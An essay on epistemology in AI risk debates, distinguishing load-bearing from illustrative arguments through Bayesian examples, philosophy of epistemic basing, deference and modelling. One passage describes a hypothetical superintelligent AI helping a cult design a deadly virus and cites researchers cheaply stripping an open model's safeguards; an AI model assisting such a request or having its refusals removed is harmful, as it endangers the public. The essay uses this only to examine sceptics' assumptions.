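# Load-bearing and illustrative arguments in disagreements about AI risk

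## What it means for an argument to support a belief

People who write about AI risk argue about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of capability, usually given as a probability distribution over dates. They also argue about whether powerful AI will cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. In both debates, the argument an author publishes may not be the main reason they hold the belief. An argument is load-bearing if losing it would substantially change its author's belief. An illustrative argument, which may be a scenario or a model, explains a belief or makes it vivid, but its author holds the belief mainly for other reasons, so refuting it gives them little reason to change their mind.

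The dispute over coherence theorems shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether an argument is load-bearing or illustrative. For about fifteen years, people worried about AI had cited theorems that supposedly show that a competent agent must act as if it gave every outcome a number and chose the action with the highest probability-weighted average, because otherwise it will sometimes follow a strategy when another available one is plainly better. If so, a very capable AI would probably pursue some goal single-mindedly. In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley posted *There are no coherence theorems*, which argues that no such theorems exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the coherence argument, did not become less worried, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

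If a proponent keeps his belief after the refutation, that is only weak evidence that the theorems never mattered to him. He might think the refutation fails. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Thornley that the post seemed wrong. *What do coherence arguments actually prove* quotes this reply and calls the community's general reaction baffling. A proponent might also accept the refutation but have plenty of other reasons for his belief. Thornley himself rated coherence arguments only a "moderately important" part of the basic case. Or the proponent might simply be stubborn.

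### The removal test

A more direct test is how much the author's belief would change if the argument no longer supported it, for example because the author found a fatal error in the argument. If the belief would change substantially, the argument is load-bearing. Finding such an error is different from learning that the conclusion is false or never having encountered the argument.

An argument that fails the test may be an illustration, a consistency check, or a rationalization. A consistency check is a calculation that someone runs to see whether an existing belief conflicts with known facts or trends. A rationalization is a reason that someone produces for a belief that other causes formed. Some authors hold the belief by deference, meaning that they adopted it because someone else holds it, without assessing that person's reasons. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind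 about it would also change their mind about the main question.

Bayes' rule makes the test exact. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AI will cause a catastrophe within some period, or odds of 1 to 4. She then meets three independent arguments with likelihood ratios of 4, 2 and 1.1. An argument's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely its evidence would be if the catastrophe were coming than if it were not. The rule multiplies the starting odds by each ratio, and removing an argument sets its ratio to 1.

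| Arguments remaining | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| All but the 1.1 argument | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| All but the 2 argument | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| All but the 4 argument | 0.55 to 1 | 35% |
| None | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |

Refuting the 1.1 argument should lower her probability by only two percentage points, while refuting the 4 argument should roughly halve it. The values in the table don't depend on how long each argument is or how well she wrote it up, so the 1.1 argument could fill most of her report.

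Whether a drop in confidence counts as "substantial" depends on how it is measured. If a forecaster at 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, loses an argument with a ratio of 4, her odds fall to about 25 to 1 and her probability to 96%. The argument is as strong as it was for the other forecaster, but losing it lowers her probability by only three points, compared with more than thirty for the other forecaster. Measured in percentage points, then, nothing that very confident people publish will seem load-bearing. Measuring in odds avoids this problem, though hardly anyone in these debates does so.

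### Logic, belief and decision

"This argument depends on that assumption" can mean at least three things, which people often confuse: the conclusion doesn't follow without the assumption, the author believes the conclusion because they believe the assumption, or a decision depends on whether the assumption is true.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains an example of the logical kind. Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* traces how much of the book relies on a discontinuity, a sudden jump in one AI system's capabilities. Without the jump, it is hard to see how a single system could get decisively ahead of everyone else, or why people could not learn to align AI (make it pursue what they intend) by trial and error. The book's route to catastrophe then fails, but other routes remain. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, as Adamczewski reports, argue that gradual progress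 could also end with human values fading from importance, if AIs spread through the economy before anyone solves the alignment problem. Their conclusion differs slightly from Bostrom's, since they seem undecided on whether to call that an existential risk. Still, an assumption can be essential to one argument even though a similar conclusion can be reached without it.

None of this shows which arguments a particular person's belief rests on. Adamczewski complains that it is not always clear which arguments motivate the people working in the field. One commenter on the essay replied that hardly any of the detailed arguments motivated him. He was moved most by the thought that AI will have a very large impact and that it is worth some effort to make that impact good. That thought does not depend on a jump or on any specific story.

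Whether an argument changes a decision depends on the decision's break-even probability as well as on how much the argument changes the belief. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20, so it is worth buying whenever the loss is more than 5% likely. The forecaster in the table should buy it at 69%, with all her arguments, and at 20%, with none of them. The argument with a factor of 4 raised her probability the most, but she should buy the precaution without it too, at 35%. If the precaution costs 13.6 units instead, the break-even probability is 68%. The argument with a factor of 1.1 then determines whether she should buy it, since she is at 69% with that argument and 67% without it.

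*The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to a critic of AI forecasting models, argues that acting on short timelines could be reasonable because being unprepared for the early arrival of powerful AI could do more harm, including mass unemployment, than preparing too early. If that is right, showing that a model is flawed is not enough to show that people who acted on an early date acted badly. The reply adds that the governance workers its author knows, who had made career choices partly because of short timelines, had not relied on the AI 2027 scenario alone. Another commenter on Adamczewski's essay had the impression that many people moved by the discontinuity argument think a discontinuity is less than 50% likely, but prepare for it anyway and would stop only if it seemed much less likely still.

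### What it is to hold a belief for a reason

The causal kind of dependence is the hardest of these to pin down. Philosophers who study it call the link between a belief and the reasons behind it the epistemic basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, the relation holds if and only if the reason is one for which the person holds the belief, so having a good reason is not enough. Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* describes two students, Anna and Barry, who have done equally well in their papers and exams and both believe they will get an A. Anna believes it because of her results, while Barry believes it because he hopes so. They could still write identical essays defending the prediction.

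On a causal account, a belief rests on the reasons that cause it. Bondy and Carter, in *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, distinguish a historical version, which counts whatever led to the belief, from a sustaining version, which counts whatever maintains it now. Somebody who began to worry about AI after reading Bostrom in 2014 might worry today because of what current systems do. The book is then still among her reasons on the historical version, but not on the sustaining one. The 2018 EA Global talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff* asked a whole community whether the reasons that first got people interested in AI were still valid and whether others had appeared. The removal test fits the sustaining version, because removing a reason that no longer sustains a belief leaves the belief unchanged.

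A person's reasons for a belief can also change while the belief stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who believes Pablo Neruda is a great poet because he thinks all great poets are revolutionaries and Neruda was one. He later sees that this inference is invalid, but by then he has also come to believe that every winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature is a great poet, and Neruda won it. He considers Neruda a great poet throughout, so an observer who checked only that opinion would miss the change in his reasons.

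A well-known problem for causal accounts is that something can help cause a belief without supporting it. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. Seeing her helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not one of his grounds for the belief. Similarly, suppose a student reads a paper on AI timelines, takes a job at an AI company because of it, and is convinced by what she sees there. The paper helped cause her belief, but refuting it now would not change her belief.

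On a counterfactual account, whether a belief rests on a reason depends on what would happen if things were different. In the version closest to the removal test, which Bondy (2017) calls dispositional in *Epistemic basing relation*, a belief rests on a reason, roughly, if and only if the person is disposed to revise the belief or give it up on losing the reason. Marshall Swain's better-known theory also counts some reasons that are not causing the belief but would cause it if the actual causes were absent and the person still believed it. Swain had in mind Keith Lehrer's example of a superstitious lawyer whose client has committed seven murders and whom everyone wants to blame for an eighth. The lawyer believes the client is innocent of the eighth because of a tarot reading. He then works through the evidence and finds an intricate proof that the client is innocent of it. He can see that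 the proof is good, but without the cards, his wish to see the case closed would keep him from believing its conclusion.

Swain holds that the lawyer's belief rests on the proof. But under the removal test, the cards are load-bearing and the proof is not, because the lawyer would stop believing without the cards and would go on believing without the proof. Yet the proof is the only one of the two he could properly present in court. Some philosophers, including Alvin Goldman, deny that this lawyer knows his client is innocent. The removal test doesn't settle that question. It identifies the reason a belief depends on, which may be much worse than the reason the believer gives publicly.

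Joseph Tolliver's objection to Swain applies fairly directly to forecasting models. In Tolliver's example, a student measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate the period. The same formula can give the length from the period, and Tolliver argues that Swain's account gets the order backwards by counting the student's belief about the period as a basis for her belief about the length. A timelines model is also a formula, linking its settings to a date. Its equations look the same whether the forecaster chose settings and accepted the resulting date or started with a date and found settings to match.

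Finally, on doxastic accounts, whether a belief rests on a reason depends on what the person believes about that reason. In the strong form, thinking that something is a good reason for a belief is enough to make the belief rest on it. Nearly every sincere published argument would then qualify. That seems too permissive, and Bondy and Carter cite John Turri's objection that someone can think a reason is good and still not base the belief on it. Bondy also mentions accounts that appeal to what people would say if asked to defend their beliefs. A published argument is direct evidence of what its author would say, but only indirect evidence of what causes the author's belief. A critic hoping to change the author's mind needs to know those causes.

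### Overdetermined beliefs

A belief is overdetermined when several arguments support it, so that losing any one of them changes little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle that is strong enough to hold the table up alone. The table would still stand if it lost either the middle leg or all four corner legs. A simple counterfactual account, on which something supports the table only if the table would fall without it, therefore has the absurd implication that neither the middle leg nor the corner legs support the table.

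Counterfactual accounts of causation face this problem in general, not only with beliefs. Andreas and Guenther (2022) list overdetermination among the difficult cases for these accounts, along with preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. For example, suppose one paper convinces a forecaster on Monday, and a different paper would otherwise have convinced her on Tuesday. Monday's paper convinced her, even though she would have held the same belief by the end of the week without it.

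Suppose A and B are independent claims, each 90% likely to be true. If at least one is true, the probability of catastrophe is 80%; if neither is, it is 20%. Both claims are false only 1% of the time, so the overall probability is 0.99 × 80% plus 0.01 × 20%, or about 79%. If A is refuted, B still has a 90% chance of being true, so the probability falls only to 74%. If B is then refuted as well, it falls to 20%. Refuting either claim therefore lowers the probability by about 5 points if it happens first and 54 if it happens second. Someone who applied the removal test to A, put it back, and then applied the test to B would call both illustrative and miss that refuting them together lowers the probability by about 59 points.

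Kevin McCain's causal account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, offers a repair. On this account, the test is whether a set of reasons would still produce the belief if all the belief's other direct causes were removed. B alone gives 74%, compared with 20% with no arguments, so B can produce the belief by itself. The removal test therefore has to cover groups of arguments as well as single ones.

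In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), written after a conference on the subject, the researcher Richard Ngo counted at least six distinct serious arguments, each of which one can accept without the others. He acknowledged that they overlap a good deal and that his way of dividing them was subjective. His list suggests that the field as a whole would survive the loss of any single argument. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because Ngo was struck by how much the attendees' reasons varied, and each attendee may have relied on only one argument.

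### Models and the people who publish them

Forecasters who build a model usually end up with at least two numbers. The model output is the date or probability that the model produces from its settings. The all-things-considered view is what the forecaster believes after adjusting for everything the model omits and for other people's opinions. One well-known model, the biological anchors report, estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Outputs can vary widely with the settings. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say of their earlier method that people disagree strongly about the future shape of one trend in it, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, which can lead to "vastly different predictions".

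Their next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), gives both kinds of number for when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A simple extrapolation of AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the settings. Extrapolating the speedup that staff report getting from AI gave mid-2028. Their main model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched a recent estimate of how much AI is already accelerating progress. Taking everything into account, all the authors expect the milestone in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

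The belief looks overdetermined, since several methods point to roughly the same period and removing any one might change little, but two of its supports depend on the same report. Lifland and colleagues name that report, by the evaluation group METR on how fast Anthropic is now making progress, as the biggest single source of their change of mind. They also took from it the acceleration figure they used to filter their main model. An error in the report would weaken both the model's output and their wider judgment, so the two are not independent supports in the way that A and B were.

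## The view that arguments should be taken as written

A reader can't run the removal test on a stranger, and she usually has only the author's essay or model. On one view, that is enough, and she should treat the published argument as the author's reason for the belief and judge it on its merits. One defense of this view is that honest authors owe readers their real reasons, so an argument they publish should be one that matters to them. The other is that any further reasons an author has don't affect whether the published argument is good.

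### What authors owe their readers

Luke Muehlhauser's *Reasoning Transparency* (2017) describes what Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, values in written analysis. He starts from the reader's question, "How should I update my view in response to this?" To answer it, the reader needs to know, among other things, how the author did the research and what could change the author's mind. Muehlhauser therefore asks authors to open with a summary that links to the details, indicate which considerations matter most to their conclusions, and state how confident they are in their major claims and what support they have for those claims.

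Asking which considerations matter most is close to asking which arguments are load-bearing. Muehlhauser admits that he hasn't always told his readers which considerations mattered most to him. For example, his report on carbohydrates and obesity doesn't make clear that randomized trials played the largest role in his conclusion.

Support for a claim can be weak, as long as the author says what kind of support it is. Muehlhauser accepts vague impressions from talking to experts, and even a source that the author has forgotten but remembers trusting. His own report on consciousness gives probabilities that various species are conscious, along with a table comparing some of the animals on four factors. He explains that he produced the probabilities by intuition, then thought about which factors seemed to be affecting his intuitions, and then filled in the table. Without this explanation, readers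 would naturally assume that he had calculated the probabilities from the table, which is only illustrative.

He also gives an example about AI, Open Philanthropy's judgment that there might be no clear way to build an advanced AI agent that avoids a certain class of problems. According to a footnote, this judgment came from reading and many informal conversations, and interested readers can find more evidence in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Anyone who refuted the book would know that Open Philanthropy had other grounds for its judgment.

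The blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand asks for something similar in *Epistemic Legibility* (2022), on her blog Aceso Under Glass. Through checking claims in nonfiction books, she came to value books that make it easy to see which claims are load-bearing and how to check them. She calls this quality epistemic legibility and says it is separate from being right. A precise figure for England's GDP in 1700, with a named method and tax record, is very legible even if it is wrong, while "Historically, England was rich" is not. She thinks the psychologist Carol Dweck's book *Mindset* is very wrong, but she credits Dweck with describing her experiments clearly enough that critics can say where they disagree. When an author's reasons are unclear, a critic has to imagine and answer every reason the author might have.

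Van Nostrand also gives authors a way to apply the removal test to their own arguments and tell readers whether a point is evidence or an example. A point is evidence if the author would change her mind on learning that it was false, and an example if she would reply that many other cases support the principle.

Van Nostrand used to break her own rule. When she had no citation for a belief she wanted to mention, she searched for the belief and linked to the first article that came up. She regrets this, partly because refuting the article wouldn't necessarily have changed her mind. She now thinks it more honest to write "I believe this but only vaguely remember the reasons why". Since even someone who cares this much about the subject used to cite reasons that weren't hers, other authors may do so too.

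Full disclosure also takes a lot of work. The charity evaluator GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation has 125 endnotes, and Muehlhauser thinks most analysts shouldn't go that far. In *How We're Thinking about Openness and Information Sharing*, Open Philanthropy decided that explaining nearly all of one's thinking was an appropriate goal for GiveWell, which exists mainly to make recommendations to the public, but not for Open Philanthropy itself.

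Some reasons are hard to write down, however hard the writer tries. *Limits to Legibility*, a reply to Van Nostrand and others, uses the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. AlphaGo's tree search is easy to follow because the "argument" is a sequence of board positions, but its neural network provides no comparable argument. Muehlhauser writes that he has only limited introspective access to why his brain produced the probabilities in his consciousness report. Many forecasters value transparency, and the AI 2027 scenario team also appeals to it, but an author who follows all of Muehlhauser's advice may still not know which of her arguments are load-bearing.

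### The genetic fallacy

If only the merits of an argument matter, authors don't have to be candid or know their own minds. In *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, Plakias (2022) even defends publishing philosophical claims that one doesn't believe.

Logicians call it the genetic fallacy to judge a belief or an argument by where it came from. Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban, and the Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021) recounts that the tobacco industry was quick to bring this up when other countries considered bans. It had no bearing on whether smoke harms bystanders. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, gives the traditional diagnosis that the critic has confused how people came to a belief with what justifies it. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, and Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic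 Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that neither depends on who is making the argument or why. By this standard, a timelines model is no worse if its author chose the settings to match a date she already believed.

Klement thinks that a belief's origin can be evidence about whether it is true. If somebody with good eyesight believes the cat is on the mat because he looked at it in daylight from a few feet away, the cat is probably on the mat. It is much harder to use a belief's origin to argue that it is false, because unreliable ways of forming beliefs are usually haphazard rather than consistently wrong, as with a magic eight-ball, which gets half of its yes-or-no questions right.

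Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2035. She then learns that a forecaster she respects believes it will, and she treats this as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises her estimate to 56%. If she later discovers that the forecaster picked the date by tossing a coin, she should go back to 30% but no lower, because a coin toss isn't evidence either way. Similarly, tracing a person's belief about AI risk to wishful thinking or social pressure shows at most that their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it, though critics who do this often write as if they had shown the belief to be false.

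That loss can still be large. Klement is especially interested in arguments that infer a claim is true because its truth best explains why someone believes it. People often reason this way about experts. If a researcher has studied AI for a decade and is worried, they conclude that she found something worrying, because that best explains her worry. Klement notes that the proper reply to such an argument can look very much like a textbook genetic fallacy. If the researcher was already worried when she started, and her worry has a different explanation, the inference fails.

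### Assessing an argument and deferring to its author

Whether an author's real reasons matter therefore depends on how the reader uses the argument. She might assess it by checking the premises and whether they support the conclusion. Or she might defer to the author and use the argument mostly as a sign of whether the author is worth believing.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) defends deferring to other people. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, although he has no evidence for the first and couldn't follow the mathematics of the second. He does have good reasons to believe that other people have good reasons for these beliefs. He argues that this makes his own beliefs rational, and that a layperson who insisted on thinking everything through for himself would end up with worse ones.

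Hardwig also notes that a layperson can rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, or who won't admit a mistake for fear of losing standing. Such accusations matter far less between peers, because peers can test the arguments, and a biased colleague "will be found out".

Hardwig argues that a layperson facing divided experts has little basis for choosing between them unless he can rank them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. He calls a hearer directly justified if she can see that the premises are true and support the conclusion. Novices rarely can, because many premises in an expert's argument belong to the expert's field and a novice can't check them. But she may still be indirectly justified. If one expert keeps rebutting the other's evidence and the other never offers a rebuttal in return, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more,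 and so is probably right. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are an unreliable sign of expertise, because coaching can produce them. He adds that a novice can also consider the experts' track records and interests, and whether other experts agree. Agreement counts for less when those others slavishly follow a guru, because counting each of them counts the guru's opinion more than once.

Goldman's indirect route relies on the author's competence, so it matters whether the published argument reflects how the author reached the conclusion. Suppose two forecasters publish the same careful model with the same date. One got the date from the model, while the other got it from a friend and adjusted the settings until they matched. A reader who can check every line should treat the two reports identically, but a reader who can't should treat them differently. The first forecaster's care with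 the model is evidence about how she reached her date. The second forecaster's care shows skill at modelling, but the date is only as reliable as the friend who supplied it.

This can also work in an author's favour. If a sloppy argument is only an illustration, its flaws reveal little about how good her actual reasons are. She may have years of experience that she can't easily put on paper. A reader who wants to defer to her then needs some other evidence of her judgment, such as a track record.

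An author's motives can matter to someone assessing an argument about AI timelines, because such an argument is almost never a deductive proof. Adding a premise to a valid proof leaves it valid, but adding a fact to a forecast can reverse it, so a reader can verify every sentence of a forecast and still be misled by what the author left out. In *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don't Believe*, Sarıhan (2022) imagines a philosopher who opposes torture but thinks one popular objection to it fails. She publishes a refutation of that objection as "A Defence of Interrogation by Torture" and leaves out the better objections, partly because including them would make the article harder to publish. Everything in the article may be correct, yet it persuades a generation of philosophers that torture is sometimes permissible.

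Sarıhan contrasts her with a philosopher who wakes up doubting her own article because a neuroscientist has tampered with her brain. This philosopher's doubt is irrelevant because she has no reason for it. An author's disbelief matters when she has reasons for it that she hasn't told her readers. Sarıhan says in a footnote that he has some doubts about his own article and won't reveal them. A careful reader who learns that an author didn't believe her argument, or believed the conclusion before she had the argument, has grounds to look for omissions. The reader should then judge the argument by what they find, whatever the author's motives were.

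### Why most readers do both

Few readers, even experts, can check all of a long technical report. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors and fewer than four pages. The team searched more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind it wanted, and split into five groups to do the analysis. Hardwig writes that many authors on such a paper won't know how a given number in it was arrived at. *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing* (Buckwalter 2023), which argues that researchers should believe their central claims, adds that much of the work behind a paper never appears in it, so readers have to trust that the researchers did what they reported and didn't leave out anything important.

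A programmer reading an AI forecast might check the arithmetic and rerun the code, but accept the estimate of how fast algorithms are improving because the author seems careful. She also can't see which versions of the forecasting model the author tried and dropped.

Suppose an argument has five independent premises and is sound only if all of them are true. A reader has checked the logic and three of the premises, and is sure of them. She takes the other two on trust and gives each an 80% chance of being true, so she thinks the argument is 64% likely to be sound. Then she learns that the author had settled on the conclusion in advance and chose those two premises to fit. If her confidence in each drops to 50%, her estimate for the whole argument drops to 25%. She hasn't committed the genetic fallacy, because her opinion of the parts she checked hasn't changed. The advice to take arguments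 as written is right for those parts, but she was relying on the author for the other two premises, so it matters how the author chose them.

### When everyone who has read the arguments agrees

Readers also defer to groups. A common reason to take AI risk seriously is that people who engage with the arguments tend to find them convincing. Philip Trammell's essay *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* explains how this could happen even if the arguments were bad. Noosphere89 (2025) quotes the essay at length in a post of the same name.

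In Trammell's model, someone hears a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. How compelling she finds them depends on their true strength plus a random error. If she doesn't find them compelling enough, she drops out. Otherwise she raises her remaining objections, hears a second round in reply, and so on. Suppose 800 people start and each round convinces half of those who hear it. After three rounds, the 100 people left have all heard the whole case and accept it. But if all 800 had heard every round, only one in eight would have accepted all three.

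Long chains of plausible steps make this worse. Suppose a case has ten steps, and each person has an independent 90% chance of accepting any given step. Only about 35% of people will accept all ten, and everyone else will reject at least one step that nine people in ten find reasonable. Believers can then truthfully say that most people who have engaged with the whole case agree with them, and that nearly everyone rejects any particular sceptic's objection. Trammell calls this an "extremely secure-feeling position", and believers would be in it whether or not the claim was true.

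Even if the arguments were load-bearing for all 100 of the people who remain, and all of them published those arguments with full reasoning transparency, their agreement would still be weak evidence. The commentator 1a3orn, whom Noosphere89 quotes, adds that a movement whose early arguments are worse should meet fewer objections later, because more of the people who would have objected have already left.

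Raemon, a LessWrong user, replied that what critics write is informative too. For a while he held back from fully accepting the case for AI risk, because it was complicated and he could imagine clever people talking him into something false. One thing that changed his mind over about four years was reading the critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, and finding that they didn't seem to understand or address the main points. His reasoning is an example of Goldman's indirect justification. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim, but thought the strong selection effect made that evidence weak.

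Noosphere89 seems right about critics who reject a particular step, since Trammell's model predicts that their objections will look wrong to the people who remain. The model explains less about critics who miss the main points, which was Raemon's complaint. But people who gave up early never heard the later arguments, so some would miss those points even if the case were bad. Better evidence would come from people who hadn't selected themselves. Trammell expects that most people picked at random would not be persuaded if they had to hear all the arguments for a claim that had gained its following in this way.

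## The view that arguments mostly illustrate a wider judgment

Muehlhauser and Van Nostrand want authors to publish the reasons their beliefs depend on. On another view, experts often can't do this, because their beliefs rest on many small observations, and any argument tidy enough to publish is at best a sample or summary of those observations. Such an expert can publish an argument she doesn't mainly rely on without misleading readers, as long as they know it is meant as an illustration.

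### Beliefs that rest on many small reasons

In a 2014 post on the GiveWell blog, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky compared two ways of reaching a decision. In sequence thinking, a person breaks the question into steps, often a chain of causes, and follows them to a conclusion. In cluster thinking, according to the reference entry *sequence vs cluster thinking*, she weighs several perspectives against each other, such as a complex model and a crude comparison with past plans that went badly.

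Karnofsky thinks sequence thinking is better for discussion, because it makes assumptions explicit, while cluster thinking is better for making decisions. But cluster thinking is hard to write down. *my notes on sequence thinking vs cluster thinking* records his difficulty in explaining which "outside views", such as expert opinion, he uses in a decision, how he weighs them, and why he is as sure of each as he is. If he is right, sensible people will often reach their conclusions by cluster thinking but write them up as a chain of steps, because readers can follow and criticize a chain.

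The forecaster in the earlier table started at 20% and had three arguments. Suppose she instead has thirty independent observations, such as a demonstration that went better than she expected, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Together they multiply her odds by about 17 and raise her probability to 81%. Losing any one of them lowers it to 80%, so none of the thirty is load-bearing, although they are all the evidence she has. If she writes an essay about her favourite observation and a critic refutes it, she may be right to hardly change her mind even if the critic is correct.

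But if all thirty came from the same few friends, they aren't independent, and nobody can point this out to her because she hasn't written them down.

Two experts can also have opposite hunches. In a footnote to *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, describes an email exchange with an acquaintance he respects enormously about whether some cheap and easy technology could end humanity. Nielsen suspects that one could, and his acquaintance thinks it extremely unlikely. Neither can prove his view, and Nielsen attributes the disagreement to their different kinds of expertise. Each man's experience may be a good reason for his own belief, but an outsider can't defer to both.

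Some authors have a further reason to hold back their best argument. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that the most convincing case for extinction risk would be a detailed, checkable route to extinction, and that publishing one would make extinction more likely. Also, any route a human can describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence. Nielsen sympathizes with an AI investor who complained that "doomers" never describe convincingly how things will go wrong, but he thinks the vagueness is worth preserving. He admits that these obstacles would exist even if the worry were "total baloney". So vague arguments aren't a sign that the worry is mistaken, but they give readers little reason to share it.

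### What illustrations are for

In *Intuition Pumps*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1996) explains that he coined the term "intuition pump" as an insult. He applied it to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Searle used it to argue that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program. Dennett said the thought experiment wasn't a proper argument. "They're not arguments, they're stories," he says of intuition pumps, and they produce an intuition instead of a conclusion.

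Dennett thinks intuition pumps, his term for thought experiments that prompt an intuitive judgment, are fine if people use them correctly, and he likes to make his own. His examples include Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon. He knows of no philosopher who thinks either is a logically sound argument, but he values them because they structure how people think about a problem. Illustrations have at least four uses in writing about AI risk.

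A single example can show that something is possible. Nielsen uses fire to show that immense destruction can be cheap and easy to cause. He finds that many people assume it can't be, since effects are usually proportional to effort. Yet one person can start a fire for free and cause many deaths and billions of dollars of damage. Such fires still happen, although the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014. The example refutes the general assumption, but it doesn't show that anything cheap could kill everyone.

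An illustration can also make an abstract claim concrete. Nielsen calls a cheap, easy technology that could end humanity a "recipe for ruin". For readers who can't imagine one, he borrows Ice-9 from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-9 is a form of water that is solid at room temperature and freezes any ordinary water it touches, so one crystal in the sea would freeze the oceans. Readers don't have to believe in Ice-9 to see that a tiny object might do enormous damage without a large source of energy. Stories about an AI that turns the world into paperclips can serve a similar purpose.

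Ice-9 can also show how a consistency check works. Some people object that if such a crystal were possible, it would already have formed by chance and frozen the oceans. This is a good objection to the belief that Ice-9 forms easily by chance. But Nielsen replies that it is only weak evidence against someone being able to design Ice-9, because even a fairly simple arrangement of molecules might never have occurred on its own. The belief that someone could design it therefore passes the check, but passing gives little reason to hold the belief. The same limit applies to any forecast offered as a consistency check, which is how some people understand the forecast behind AI 2027.

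The remaining use is to bring out hidden assumptions, and Nielsen's 2025 essay has a clear example. A member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligent AI to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like ebola, and to help release it. Nielsen says the scenario is "not intended to convince anyone to be concerned about existential risk". He uses it to examine what each of sceptics' usual objections takes for granted.

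Sceptics who say that developers will train AI to refuse such requests assume that nobody will remove the safeguards. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars making an open model far more helpful for this purpose. Other sceptics say that the cultist could already find everything in the scientific literature, but this is reassuring only if AI won't be much better than he is at putting it together. Still others doubt that anyone wants an apocalypse. Nielsen points to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, some of whose leaders tried to cause one and made sarin gas.

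He thinks the best objection is that institutions will respond to the danger as they have to earlier ones, for example by controlling the equipment for making viruses. That depends on AI improving slowly enough for institutions to keep up. A reader who still isn't worried at least knows she is relying on that assumption.

### Planning with flawed models

Forecasting models need a similar defense, because even their builders usually agree that they are wrong in many details. In *Why Model?*, Joshua Epstein (2008) answers critics of modelling by arguing that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already using an implicit model, with hidden assumptions that nobody has tested for consistency. The only choice, he argues, is whether to write the model down. He lists sixteen reasons other than prediction for doing so, including finding the plausible range of outcomes and exposing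 conventional wisdom that conflicts with the data.

A planner can therefore learn something from a model whose dates she doesn't believe. Suppose a model defines a milestone as AI completing tasks 64 times as long as it can now, which takes six doublings. The milestone is two years away if each doubling takes four months, and four years away if each takes eight. Requiring tasks twice as long adds only one more doubling, or four to eight months. The planner learns that she should spend her time measuring the doubling time rather than arguing about exactly how long the tasks must be.

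That lesson would hold despite many possible errors in the model, but not all. For example, if each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, the seventh takes longer than the first six combined, so it matters a lot where the bar is. A flawed model is therefore useful only if its flaws don't affect what the planner wants to learn from it.

Defenders of flawed models add that if powerful AI is close, a well-tested model could come too late for planners to use. They also argue that someone who ignores AI forecasts and carries on as before is relying on an unstated forecast of her own. Nielsen's comparison with climate science suggests how long a good model could take. Early in the twentieth century, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether humans could warm the climate because they believed different toy models. Satisfactory models began to appear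 only in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus formed only in the 1980s and 1990s.

Arrhenius was right about the direction, but a planner in 1910 would have struggled to know which toy model to trust. The defense is a good reason for planners to use explicit models, preferably several, but a much weaker reason to believe the date that any one of them produces.

### How detail misleads

A detailed story can feel more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda to 142 undergraduates as an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second answer, which can't be right because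 every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

Knowing the subject didn't prevent the mistake. When practising physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms by probability, an average of 91% put the combination of an unlikely symptom and a likely one above the unlikely symptom alone. Training in statistics helped more, as only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake about Linda when they rated both statements on a scale.

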